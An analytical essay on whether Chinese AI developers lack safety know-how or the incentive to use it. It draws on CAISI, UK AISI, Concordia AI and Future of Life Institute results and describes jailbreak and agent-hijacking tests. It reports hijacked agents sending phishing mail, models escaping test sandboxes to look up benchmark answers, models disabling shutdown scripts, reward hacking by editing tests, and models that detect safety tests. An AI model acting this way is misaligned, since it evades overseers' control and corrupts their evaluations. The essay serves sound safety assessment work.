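The simplest test is to ask the model for something harmful. CAISI has a private set of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, including sabotage and evading common defences. Security professionals do much of this work lawfully, so CAISI gives every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. Other AI models then judge whether the tested model complied fully. A refusal is weak evidence that the developer understands safety. In the *R1dacted* experiments, ten examples were enough to make a model refuse nearly every question on one subject, and a developer could write ten examples without knowing much about attackers.

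CAISI then disguises the same requests with 30 public jailbreaks and reports the most effective one for each model. It also checks how much relevant detail each answer contains, because a model can agree to help and then write something useless. A developer whose model passes has probably at least collected the published jailbreaks and trained against them. That takes some knowledge of how refusals fail, but the model may still be vulnerable to unpublished jailbreaks.

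A long agent task may contain no openly harmful request. CAISI gives the model tools and a copy of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, and asks it to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. It counts how many messages the model sends, up to 300, before the model refuses or a filter stops it. To do well, a developer must have realised that work can be dangerous even when the user sounds innocent. But a developer whose model never refuses may also have realised this and decided to allow the work, because defenders write exploits too, to find out how serious a flaw is.

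In agent hijacking, the attacker is someone other than the user. CAISI explains that agents read emails, websites and code, where an attacker can plant instructions for the agent to follow, such as sending out the user's private data. In CAISI's current test, agents work in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. CAISI tries 31 published attacks, then uses an automated system to search for new ones tailored to each model. This search is a good way to find out whether a defence works against attacks its developer had not already seen. However, the victim of a hijacking is usually the developer's own customer, so a developer has a commercial reason to prevent it even if it cares little about harm to other people.

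### CAISI's results from DeepSeek to Kimi K3

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found the DeepSeek models much less secure. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions as agents built on the American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details.

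One of the four American models was gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI had published the month before. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5 to 12 per cent for the American models under public jailbreaks. If that range includes gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download resisted known jailbreaks about as well as the closed ones, so publishing weights does not explain why DeepSeek's refusals were so weak.

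CAISI does this work under political direction. President Trump's AI Action Plan requires it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". Its methods therefore deserve close reading, although not all of its later findings have favoured the American side.

CAISI's next two assessments include no results on how the models respond to dangerous requests. In November 2025 it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for capability and political censorship, and found heavy censorship in Chinese but much less in English. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which used some private tests, found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. If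 a developer's own tests can overstate capability that much, its own safety results also need outside checks.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, had much more mixed results than DeepSeek's models. It refused most of the 30 malicious requests, even with a public jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten exploit-development tasks. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would have about a 6 per cent chance of refusing none of ten, so GLM-5.2's true refusal rate for them is probably low. All ten tasks involved the same piece of software, though, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

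GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 did best at resisting hijacking. None of the published attacks worked on it, and it withstood more rounds of the automated search than other open-weight models, though fewer than the closed American ones.

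These results could mean that Z.ai trained its model against malicious wording and known attacks but thought less about dangerous work with no stated purpose. They could also mean that Z.ai chose to allow exploit development. Z.ai's own results on safeguards, hijacking or hacking ability might have shown whether it knew the model would do such work, but it published none.

Kimi K3's safeguards likewise stopped neither exploit development nor an attack on a simulated company network, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026). K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so K3's one success shows only that it can attack small, weakly defended systems. The assessment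 covered only hacking, so it did not test how K3 would respond to biology questions or hijacking.

CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 support the claim that these models were generally easier to misuse or hijack than the American models tested alongside them. The Kimi K3 report gives no safeguard results for American models, so it doesn't allow the same comparison. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to take direct action against China's AI developers (CNAS, 2026). In August it cited CAISI's five reports when it described Chinese safeguards as "consistently weak", but only three of the reports tested safeguards, and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking does not fit that description.

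### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October Moonshot tried to make its next model less able to hack, instead of relying on it to refuse. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with far more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises particular kinds of task. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot saw the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rise steadily during this stage, although nobody had tried to teach it to hack. The company traced the ability to security material in the general data for an intermediate stage of training, and to security tasks among those the model later practised. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

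It then measured the effect on an in-house test, using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
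|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Maier points out that the resulting score of 81 per cent is still high for a model that anyone can download.

Moonshot set its target relative to other models rather than aiming for a low score. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) says the company aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By its figures, K3.1 Pro also scored above DeepSeek's open-weight model before the removal and below it afterward. A relative standard like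 this is weak because the permitted level of danger rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

Even so, this is good evidence that a follower can have know-why. Moonshot noticed a danger arising from ordinary training, found its source, tried a remedy and compared the result with an untreated version. It may have taken the idea of filtering training data from published research, but it could not have learned where its own model's hacking ability came from by collecting Claude's answers. The remedy also suits open-weight models, because people who download a model can often remove its refusals easily, while restoring a missing skill takes suitable data and more training. Outsiders can't check the comparison, though, because Moonshot ran it on its own test.

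Independent tests of K3.1 Pro were less encouraging. UK AISI reports that the model refused none of the hacking tasks. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest one. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), of the research organisation FAR.AI, found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model answered only 0.3 per cent of direct harmful requests but that its safeguards were easy to bypass. Moonshot evidently understood part of the problem, but these tests can't show whether it was unable or unwilling to do more.

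Z.ai also became more cautious. It had published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, but in August it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release because of the model's ability to find and exploit flaws. A two-week delay is a disadvantage for a company that competes on speed, but it does not show how much the controls improved.

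Chinese AI companies still rarely publish safety results for their models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021. SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 of them, and the companies had published those results by launch for only nine. The companies may have run other tests privately. Without the same count for American developers, the figure can't show that followers disclose less than originators.

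### Trends across developers

CAISI usually tests a model around the time of its release, and its methods change between reports, so its results don't reliably show whether a developer is improving. Concordia AI, which runs China's first independent platform for monitoring frontier AI risks, tracks developers over time. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers worldwide. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores. The risk from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax models rose and then fell in hacking, biology and chemistry, while the risk from Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply in biology. For Grok, from the American company xAI, the risk that the model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, known as loss-of-control risk, rose sharply.

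These results partly support the pessimistic view. Two leading originators did best, and several companies accused of copying did worse. Even Grok fits this pattern, since Musk has said that xAI partly distilled OpenAI's technology. But three of the accused companies later improved, and being an originator did not guarantee a good score. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 on a test with 31 jailbreak methods. Google's models did not, although its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models.

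In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that the platform's risk scores had risen severalfold. Overall risk can rise even as safeguards improve if dangerous abilities grow faster. The August figures also followed the launch of a new version of the platform, so a change of method may explain some of the rise.

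CAICT, a Chinese government-backed institute, has also found room for improvement. In July 2025 it tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated nine of them medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable", according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT keeps most of its published results anonymous, which makes them less useful to a company choosing between models.

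DeepSeek is the clearest case of a follower improving. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the August version of V4 Pro substantially safer than the April version, though still vulnerable to determined attackers. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no power to change the findings. Because DeepSeek improved this much in four months, it probably wasn't missing knowledge that takes years to acquire.

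### Errors in comparing safeguards

A model tested on its own will usually look less safe than a service with added filters, whoever built them. Concordia AI tested the same DeepSeek model with and without additional guardrails. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 per cent of relevant cases without the guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and the guardrails raised its scores under attack by between 18 and 47 points. A tester who compared the model without guardrails to another company's filtered service could easily mistake the effect of the filters for a difference in the developers' understanding of safety.

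CAISI used different set-ups for different parts of its GLM-5.2 assessment. Every model kept its trained refusals, but the filters around them varied:

| What CAISI measured | American models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Filters off | No filters |
| Safeguards and hijacking | Filters on | No filters |

The set-up in the bottom row is a reasonable way to test what a criminal could do with each model, because a criminal can run GLM-5.2 without filters but not Claude. It is a poor measure of what Z.ai knows about safety, because Z.ai's own online service may have filters, and CAISI did not test that service. Some of the American advantage on biology questions may come from filters that Z.ai could also build, or already has. To compare what two developers understand, a tester should run both models through their developers' own services, or both without filters.

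Publishing weights also causes problems that can be mistaken for effects of copying. Removable refusals, for example, affect OpenAI's gpt-oss as much as Kimi. Isolating the effect of copying would require running the same tests on followers' and originators' open-weight models. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with a group that included gpt-oss comes closest, and DeepSeek did far worse. But DeepSeek and OpenAI differ in many ways besides copying, and Kimi K3 rarely lied in the identity-swap experiment even though Moonshot has also been accused of copying.

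The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results at building exploits. This is a plausible account of the model's abilities, but it would not explain why K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

A refusal rate alone is a poor measure of safety. GLM-5.2 and K3.1 Pro refused nearly all or most direct requests, but both then took on hacking tasks without objection. A model that refused everything would have a perfect score and be useless. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Concordia AI often saw models recognise its shutdown tests, so its figures of 40 and 12 per cent may not match what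 the model would do in real use.

The effort needed to break a safeguard is often a better measure of its strength than whether it can be broken. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, whose safeguards differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to break them. A pass-or-fail result would have hidden this difference, because UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

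Originators' models can also fail in ways that look like carelessness. In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment supplied by UK AISI. Constantin adds that K3 did so to look up a benchmark's answers online. Frontier Security's founder saw this as a sign that K3 lacks guardrails. But models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped from tests in the preceding weeks, and The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) notes that the American models also hacked outside organisations, including the model-sharing company Hugging Face. K3 did not try to break into other companies' websites.

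If K3's escape shows that Moonshot did not understand its own model, then the escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models show the same about those companies. To their credit, the two American companies reported the escapes themselves, which gave other developers a chance to learn from them, whereas an outside firm reported K3's.

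## Telling a developer that lacks knowledge from one that lacks the incentive

GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-development tasks. Z.ai may have overlooked that kind of misuse or decided to allow it. The model would behave the same way in either case, so an assessor also has to examine the company. In the valsartan case, the best clue to what Huahai's staff knew was a scientist's email rather than the contaminated tablets.

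### What to ask a developer for

The hazard analysis is a good place to start. It is a written account of how a system could cause harm, and a developer should make one before deciding what to test. A follower can copy an originator's tests without doing this analysis. If a developer gives its model a web browser but its analysis omits the risk of hijacking through web pages, it probably copied its list of hazards from a company with a different product.

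Tests for dangerous capabilities are also revealing, because they are easy to run badly. Suppose a model refuses to answer 95 of 100 questions about making pathogens, and its developer reports that the model has little knowledge of biology. The developer has copied the test without understanding that it measured refusals rather than knowledge. Leading developers avoid this mistake by testing a version of the model without refusal training.

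A safety framework sets out which test results would make the developer add protections or hold back a release. It matters only if the thresholds are specific and somebody has the authority to enforce them. An assessor should ask who can stop a launch, whether that person is also responsible for the launch date, and when they last stopped one. Incident reports also help, since a company that has run a popular model for a year without recording any incidents is probably not looking for them.

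Explanations are the best evidence of know-why. The assessor can ask why the developer chose a protection, what it tried first, and when the protection would stop working. A well-read employee might answer these questions from published papers, so the assessor should then change something and ask the developer to predict the result. For example, the assessor can ask how often the model will refuse if the harmful step comes at the end of a long task instead of the beginning, then run the test and compare. A developer whose predictions are usually right understands its protection, even if it has written little down.

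Few outsiders get this kind of access. Most have to work from what companies publish.

### How nine companies scored

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, is the broadest comparison of this kind. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas the experts knew best, against fixed standards and not against each other. The overall score averages the six areas, with a C worth 2 and an A worth 4. The table shows four of the areas. "Current harms" covers models' results on safety benchmarks and what has gone wrong in use.

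| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F |
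| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

Three companies that originated much of the field ranked highest, which fits the pessimistic view of followers. But Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms while failing on risk assessment. The two companies' models apparently behave better than their published analysis suggests. Either the companies keep some of their analysis private, or they have trained in good behaviour without much analysis.

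### Followers outside China

Arguments about followers tend to turn into arguments about China, because most of the companies that American officials accuse of copying are Chinese. On the index, the three Chinese companies average 0.74, and the three other companies that trail the leaders (Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral) average 0.77. The three leaders average 2.32. The comparison is rough, with only three companies in each group, but it doesn't support the idea that Chinese developers score badly because they are Chinese.

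The grades do not prove that following is to blame either. All three companies with an F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) were founded in 2023, so they could be too new to have built a safety organisation. Anthropic is only two years older, but its founders had worked at OpenAI. Alibaba Cloud has existed since 2009 and still got a D-, though it has not been building chatbots for most of that time.

Mistral's case is hard to explain if missing knowledge is the main problem. Its founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and hiring should transfer more understanding of why safety practices matter than any other route. Yet Mistral came last, and the reviewers found that its leadership consistently plays down the risks of advanced AI and sometimes dismisses them. People who have worked at an originator and conclude that the danger is exaggerated may be wrong, but they have had access to the arguments.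 However, researchers who left to start a company may never have worked on safety.

xAI is informative in another way, because it has published a safety framework. The reviewers credited it with some useful thresholds but found nobody with defined authority to act on them, and no procedure linking a breach to a decision about release. It has the written procedures without the organisation. Its grade also fell from D to F in about half a year. Companies can lose knowledge that quickly if the right people leave, but a loss of interest would have the same effect. This was also the first time xAI had not returned the institute's questionnaire.

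### How far to trust the grades

A company that does careful work and publishes none of it will get a poor grade. The Future of Life Institute concedes that poor transparency is difficult to tell from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. This is a serious limitation here, because a company with a low grade may be secretive rather than ignorant or indifferent. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the questionnaire. These are four of the five lowest-scoring companies.

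Two of the ten indicators for information sharing also measure cooperation with campaigners: whether the company filled in the institute's own questionnaire, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Leaving out the whole information-sharing area and averaging the other five letter grades changes the ranking only by moving Alibaba ahead of Z.ai. But reviewers also had to rely on disclosure in the other areas, so this check removes only part of the bias.

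Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build safety controls to suit their own situation. This is a reasonable defence of missing filters but a poor one of missing tests for dangerous capabilities, since customers need to know what the model can do to add the right controls. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that its panel includes several prominent people who share its concerns.

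The reviewers were strict with the leading companies. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to control future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. None had tested its flagship model with human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a harmful task with and without the AI's help. The reviewers also criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override its safety advisers.

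The reviewers' main complaint was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic, for instance, replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer described a general rule that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's results that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

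These four companies still knew why they had made the pledges when they weakened them. If originators with large safety teams loosen their rules because of competition, a follower with loose rules does not necessarily lack knowledge. A company may also weaken a pledge in good faith because it has learned that its old threshold was in the wrong place, although that would not explain why the new one should depend on what its rivals do.

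### What Chinese developers did in 2026

Several Chinese developers changed their practices after the index stopped collecting evidence in early June. What companies published, whom they hired and what they delayed are better evidence of change than the commitments they signed, because signing takes little effort. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, from AI Frontiers, reports that by 2025 no Chinese company had fulfilled the safety commitments it signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Another 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

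DeepSeek started furthest behind. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company did not appear to have done any safety testing before releasing V3.2 in December 2025. Nine months later, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was listed as an author of a paper on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task. For example, an agent that has to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) reports the paper's finding that agents were already exploiting loopholes in this way. Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's countermeasures in its October brief.

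Like Moonshot's work on hacking, this is good evidence of know-why, because the loopholes were in DeepSeek's own training. It is weaker evidence of willingness, because a coding model that cheats is also a worse product, which gave DeepSeek a commercial reason to fix the problem. When Concordia AI tested the August version of V4 Pro, it saw the model cheat by looking up answers directly or exploiting flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problem. That version came out before the paper did, so the result doesn't show whether the countermeasures work.

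In August, TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) described a new top-level department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In October, ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, created another department, for alignment and preparedness. 杨 (2026), in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险*, reports that the Seed department's head, Yan Lin, answers to Wu Yonghui, who leads Seed, and that Seed is the first leading Chinese laboratory with a separate department for this work. At the other leading Chinese laboratories, the work had mostly been part of company-wide compliance.

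The change brings the safety staff closer to the people who train the models, which should help them learn what goes wrong and why. It may not make them more independent, since Wu is presumably responsible for launches too. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) adds that Seed wanted to recruit ten researchers and promised them computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier-model teams. Ten is a lot by local standards, since CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main Chinese companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction.

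Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August after a two-week delay. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying open weights. The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. People who download the weights get the effects of that training but not the screening and monitoring systems.

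Z.ai also disclosed more about GLM-5.3 than it had about GLM-5.2. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, found a section in the new model's documentation where Z.ai admitted that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected. On one test of exploiting flaws, the score rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. Since Z.ai reported its surprise, it was at least measuring the right thing. It did not predict the jump, but Moonshot had not set out to teach Kimi K3.1 Pro to hack either, and originators' models have surprised them too.

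According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the GLM-5.3 licence requires an organisation to pass a security review only if its annual revenue exceeds $10 billion and it wants to offer the model to others as a service. A rule written purely to prevent misuse would probably not depend on revenue, since a criminal with a rented server needs no review under this one. The companies that do need a review reach the most users, but they are also Z.ai's largest potential competitors in selling access to the model.

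### Why a developer that knows better may still cut safety

Competition can produce all of the failures that people attribute to ignorance. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) show how in *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is:

score = c − s

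The team with the highest score wins, and the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster equals its safety level, s. Safety therefore protects everyone but slows down the team that takes the precautions.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, so its score, capability minus safety, is 0.2. A follower with a capability of 0.5 can beat that only if its own safety level is below 0.3. If the follower wins, the chance of a disaster is more than 70 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if the leader wins. These figures would be the same even if the follower had read every published safety paper and employed the leader's former staff, because the score does not include knowledge.

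Whether the follower wants to win on those terms depends on what the paper calls enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. The follower's expected payoffs in this example are:

| Enmity (e) | If the leader wins | If the follower wins with safety just under 0.3 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
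| 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | about 0.30 | Let the leader win |
| 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | just under 0.30 | Let the leader win, barely |
| 1 | 0.6 × 0 = 0 | about 0.30 | Cut safety |

The leader has to take this into account. If its advantage in capability is d, the follower can overtake it with any safety level below s − d, and gains from doing so when s − d is greater than (1 − e)s. The follower is therefore tempted to cut safety whenever s is greater than d/e. With an advantage of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.6 without tempting the follower. If the follower closes the gap to 0.1, that limit falls to 0.2. So a fast follower can make the originator less safe as well, even if the follower never wins. The weakened pledges to pause look much like this effect, though companies have other reasons to loosen a rule that might cost them billions.

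Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and greater enmity between them can both increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger can also grow as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) revisits that result with a model in which a better score improves a team's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. Races in which a small lead matters a lot are usually more dangerous. Teams that learn they are close to a rival in capability cut safety, while teams that learn they are far apart are under less pressure to do so. Public benchmarks constantly give AI developers this information, and because the best open-weight models are only a few months behind, the benchmarks mostly show developers that they are close, which is the more dangerous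 case.

Neither model closely describes the AI industry. There is no single finishing line, and a company that comes second can still make a lot of money. Many followers sell a cheaper product and may not be trying to come first. Safety can also help a company commercially. Seed said it created the new department because safety will determine whether companies can deploy models at scale, and a business customer will look for another supplier if its agent deletes its files.

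The assumption that knowledge makes no difference is also too strong, because a developer that knows more can give up less to get the same protection. One can add this to the first model by multiplying s by k, the score lost per unit of safety, so that the score becomes c − ks. In the original example k is 1. If the follower learns a method that halves k, it can beat the leader's 0.2 with any safety level below 0.6, twice the previous limit. But if the leader uses the method too, its score rises to 0.5, and the follower can't win even with no safety.

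This makes the two explanations harder to separate. A developer that doesn't know an efficient method needs more resources to get the same protection. If it decides against the protection, it looks indifferent, and in a sense it is, but it might have agreed to use the efficient method. CMLKevin and Sun describe something like this mixture. They write that safety expertise is scarce in China, but also that project leaders want their senior researchers working on capability and that companies think they would lose too much by slowing development. They are raising money for a service that would audit training tasks, so they have an interest in stressing the shortage, but they give a concrete example. Two-thirds of the training environments that Xiaomi published for one of its models leaked information through the code's change history, where an agent might find the answer it is supposed to work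 out.

### Observations that would tell them apart

The most useful evidence comes from moments when either the knowledge or the incentive changes and the other stays the same.

| What happens | If knowledge was missing | If incentive was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A customer or regulator demands a protection | Slow improvement, with failed attempts and new hires | Improvement within weeks |
| An outsider publishes a fault and a workable fix | The next version includes the fix | The fault remains |
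| A failure also makes the product worse | The developer struggles with it like any other | The developer fixes it and leaves harmless-to-sales failures alone |
| An assessor asks why a protection is absent | Staff had not thought of it, or misjudge what it does | Staff explain it accurately and give a reason for leaving it out |
| An investigator reads internal messages | Nobody raised the hazard | Somebody raised it and a manager overruled them |

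A developer that is merely new should improve with experience, even if nobody demands improvement or publishes a fix. It should also resemble the originators at the same age. OpenAI took eight years to publish a safety framework, and Anthropic took a little over two. DeepSeek and Mistral are now about three years old and had no framework when the index appeared, although there were several they could have copied.

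Chinese regulators have already run a version of the first test. Binding rules require companies to assess their services before release and to make their models refuse certain content, with penalties of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover. But when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence, no binding national rule dealt explicitly with the most extreme risks of advanced AI. Chinese developers put a lot of work into filtering political content and published little about biological weapons, so they evidently respond to demands. But the comparison is not quite fair, because filtering political topics is easier than finding out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

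Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance quickly withdrew agent features from their chatbots in the summer to comply with new rules on AI services that imitate people. Switching off a feature takes no understanding of its dangers, so their speed shows only that they had a strong incentive to obey. Alibaba's features were to stay offline until it could work out how to comply, which suggests that it did not yet know. How long the features take to return, and what has changed when they do, will be more informative.

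Europe may soon provide better evidence. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. If the Office asks a developer for its risk assessment, the date on the document matters as much as the contents. An assessment written before the release shows that the developer had already thought through the risks, while a developer that writes one in the two weeks after the request could have done so all along.

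Refusing to join a voluntary scheme is much harder to interpret. About 190 organisations, including Mistral, signed the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content, but the main Chinese model developers did not, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026). The article suggests that signing could bring them into conflict with Chinese limits on exporting advanced models. A company in that position may understand the code and want to follow it.

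DeepSeek is about to face the second test in the table. In October the Beijing group Fangcun AI found that V4.1 Flash, when warned that it was about to be shut down, disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of trials. The figure was 2 per cent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) notes that DeepSeek did not pay for the tests and that the model often seemed to recognise them. A month later Concordia AI published its similar result for V4 Pro.

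Before October, DeepSeek might not have known about this behaviour. Now it has two independent reports of it and a partial remedy, since an operator can add a one-sentence instruction to allow shutdown. Training the model to allow shutdown without the instruction would take more work, but a company that can study reward hacking can probably do it. If DeepSeek's next models still resist shutdown about 40 per cent of the time, missing knowledge will be a poor explanation. If the rate falls sharply, that will be evidence that DeepSeek mainly needed someone to point out the problem, or that public scrutiny gave it a reason to act. To tell those two apart, an outsider would have to report a fault to DeepSeek in private and see whether DeepSeek fixed it.

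## Passing safety understanding on to followers

Originators and governments can respond in several ways to a follower whose safety work falls short, but each response supplies only some of the four layers. When Fangcun AI reported that DeepSeek's model resisted being shut down, DeepSeek learned about a fault it could fix, but not how to find other faults itself.

| Option | What it can supply | Main risk |
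|---|---|---|
| Publish safety methods | Written procedures, and know-why if the account includes what failed | Attackers read them too, and some methods also improve capability |
| Share tests and incident reports | Written procedures and some know-why | Followers train their models to pass the tests |
| Test models jointly | Evidence of whether behaviour is safe, and some know-why if the testers explain their methods | Rivals learn how close they are to each other |
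| Send or exchange people | Know-why, and working habits an organisation can adopt | Capability secrets leak |
| Restrict access | Nothing directly, but it buys time | Followers cut corners to catch up, and contact ends |
| Do nothing | Whatever followers learn from their own accidents | Other people suffer the accidents |

None of these options supplies the willingness to delay a launch, although a customer or regulator can insist on a delay.

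### Explaining nuclear locks to a rival

The United States faced these choices with nuclear weapons. By 1960 it had stationed many of them with its European allies, sometimes with little more than an American sentry to stop an ally from using one. Engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, developed permissive action links (PALs), locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for the American weapons assigned to NATO.

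That December John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that the Soviet government would hear about them. He explained their purpose, but the United States kept the designs secret because someone who knew how a lock worked might find a way round it. The Soviet Union later fitted locks to its own weapons, though the public record does not show how much the American disclosure influenced that decision. Soviet engineers could already build electrical devices of this kind, so they needed a reason to build locks more than instructions for building them.

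France received more detailed help. From the early 1970s American officials secretly advised its weapons designers. American law restricted what the officials could reveal, so they used "negative guidance", in which the French described their plans and the Americans indicated when they were going wrong. Experts can pass on judgement this way that no document contains. But the Americans helped with missiles and warhead design as well as safety, so France's weapons also became more capable.

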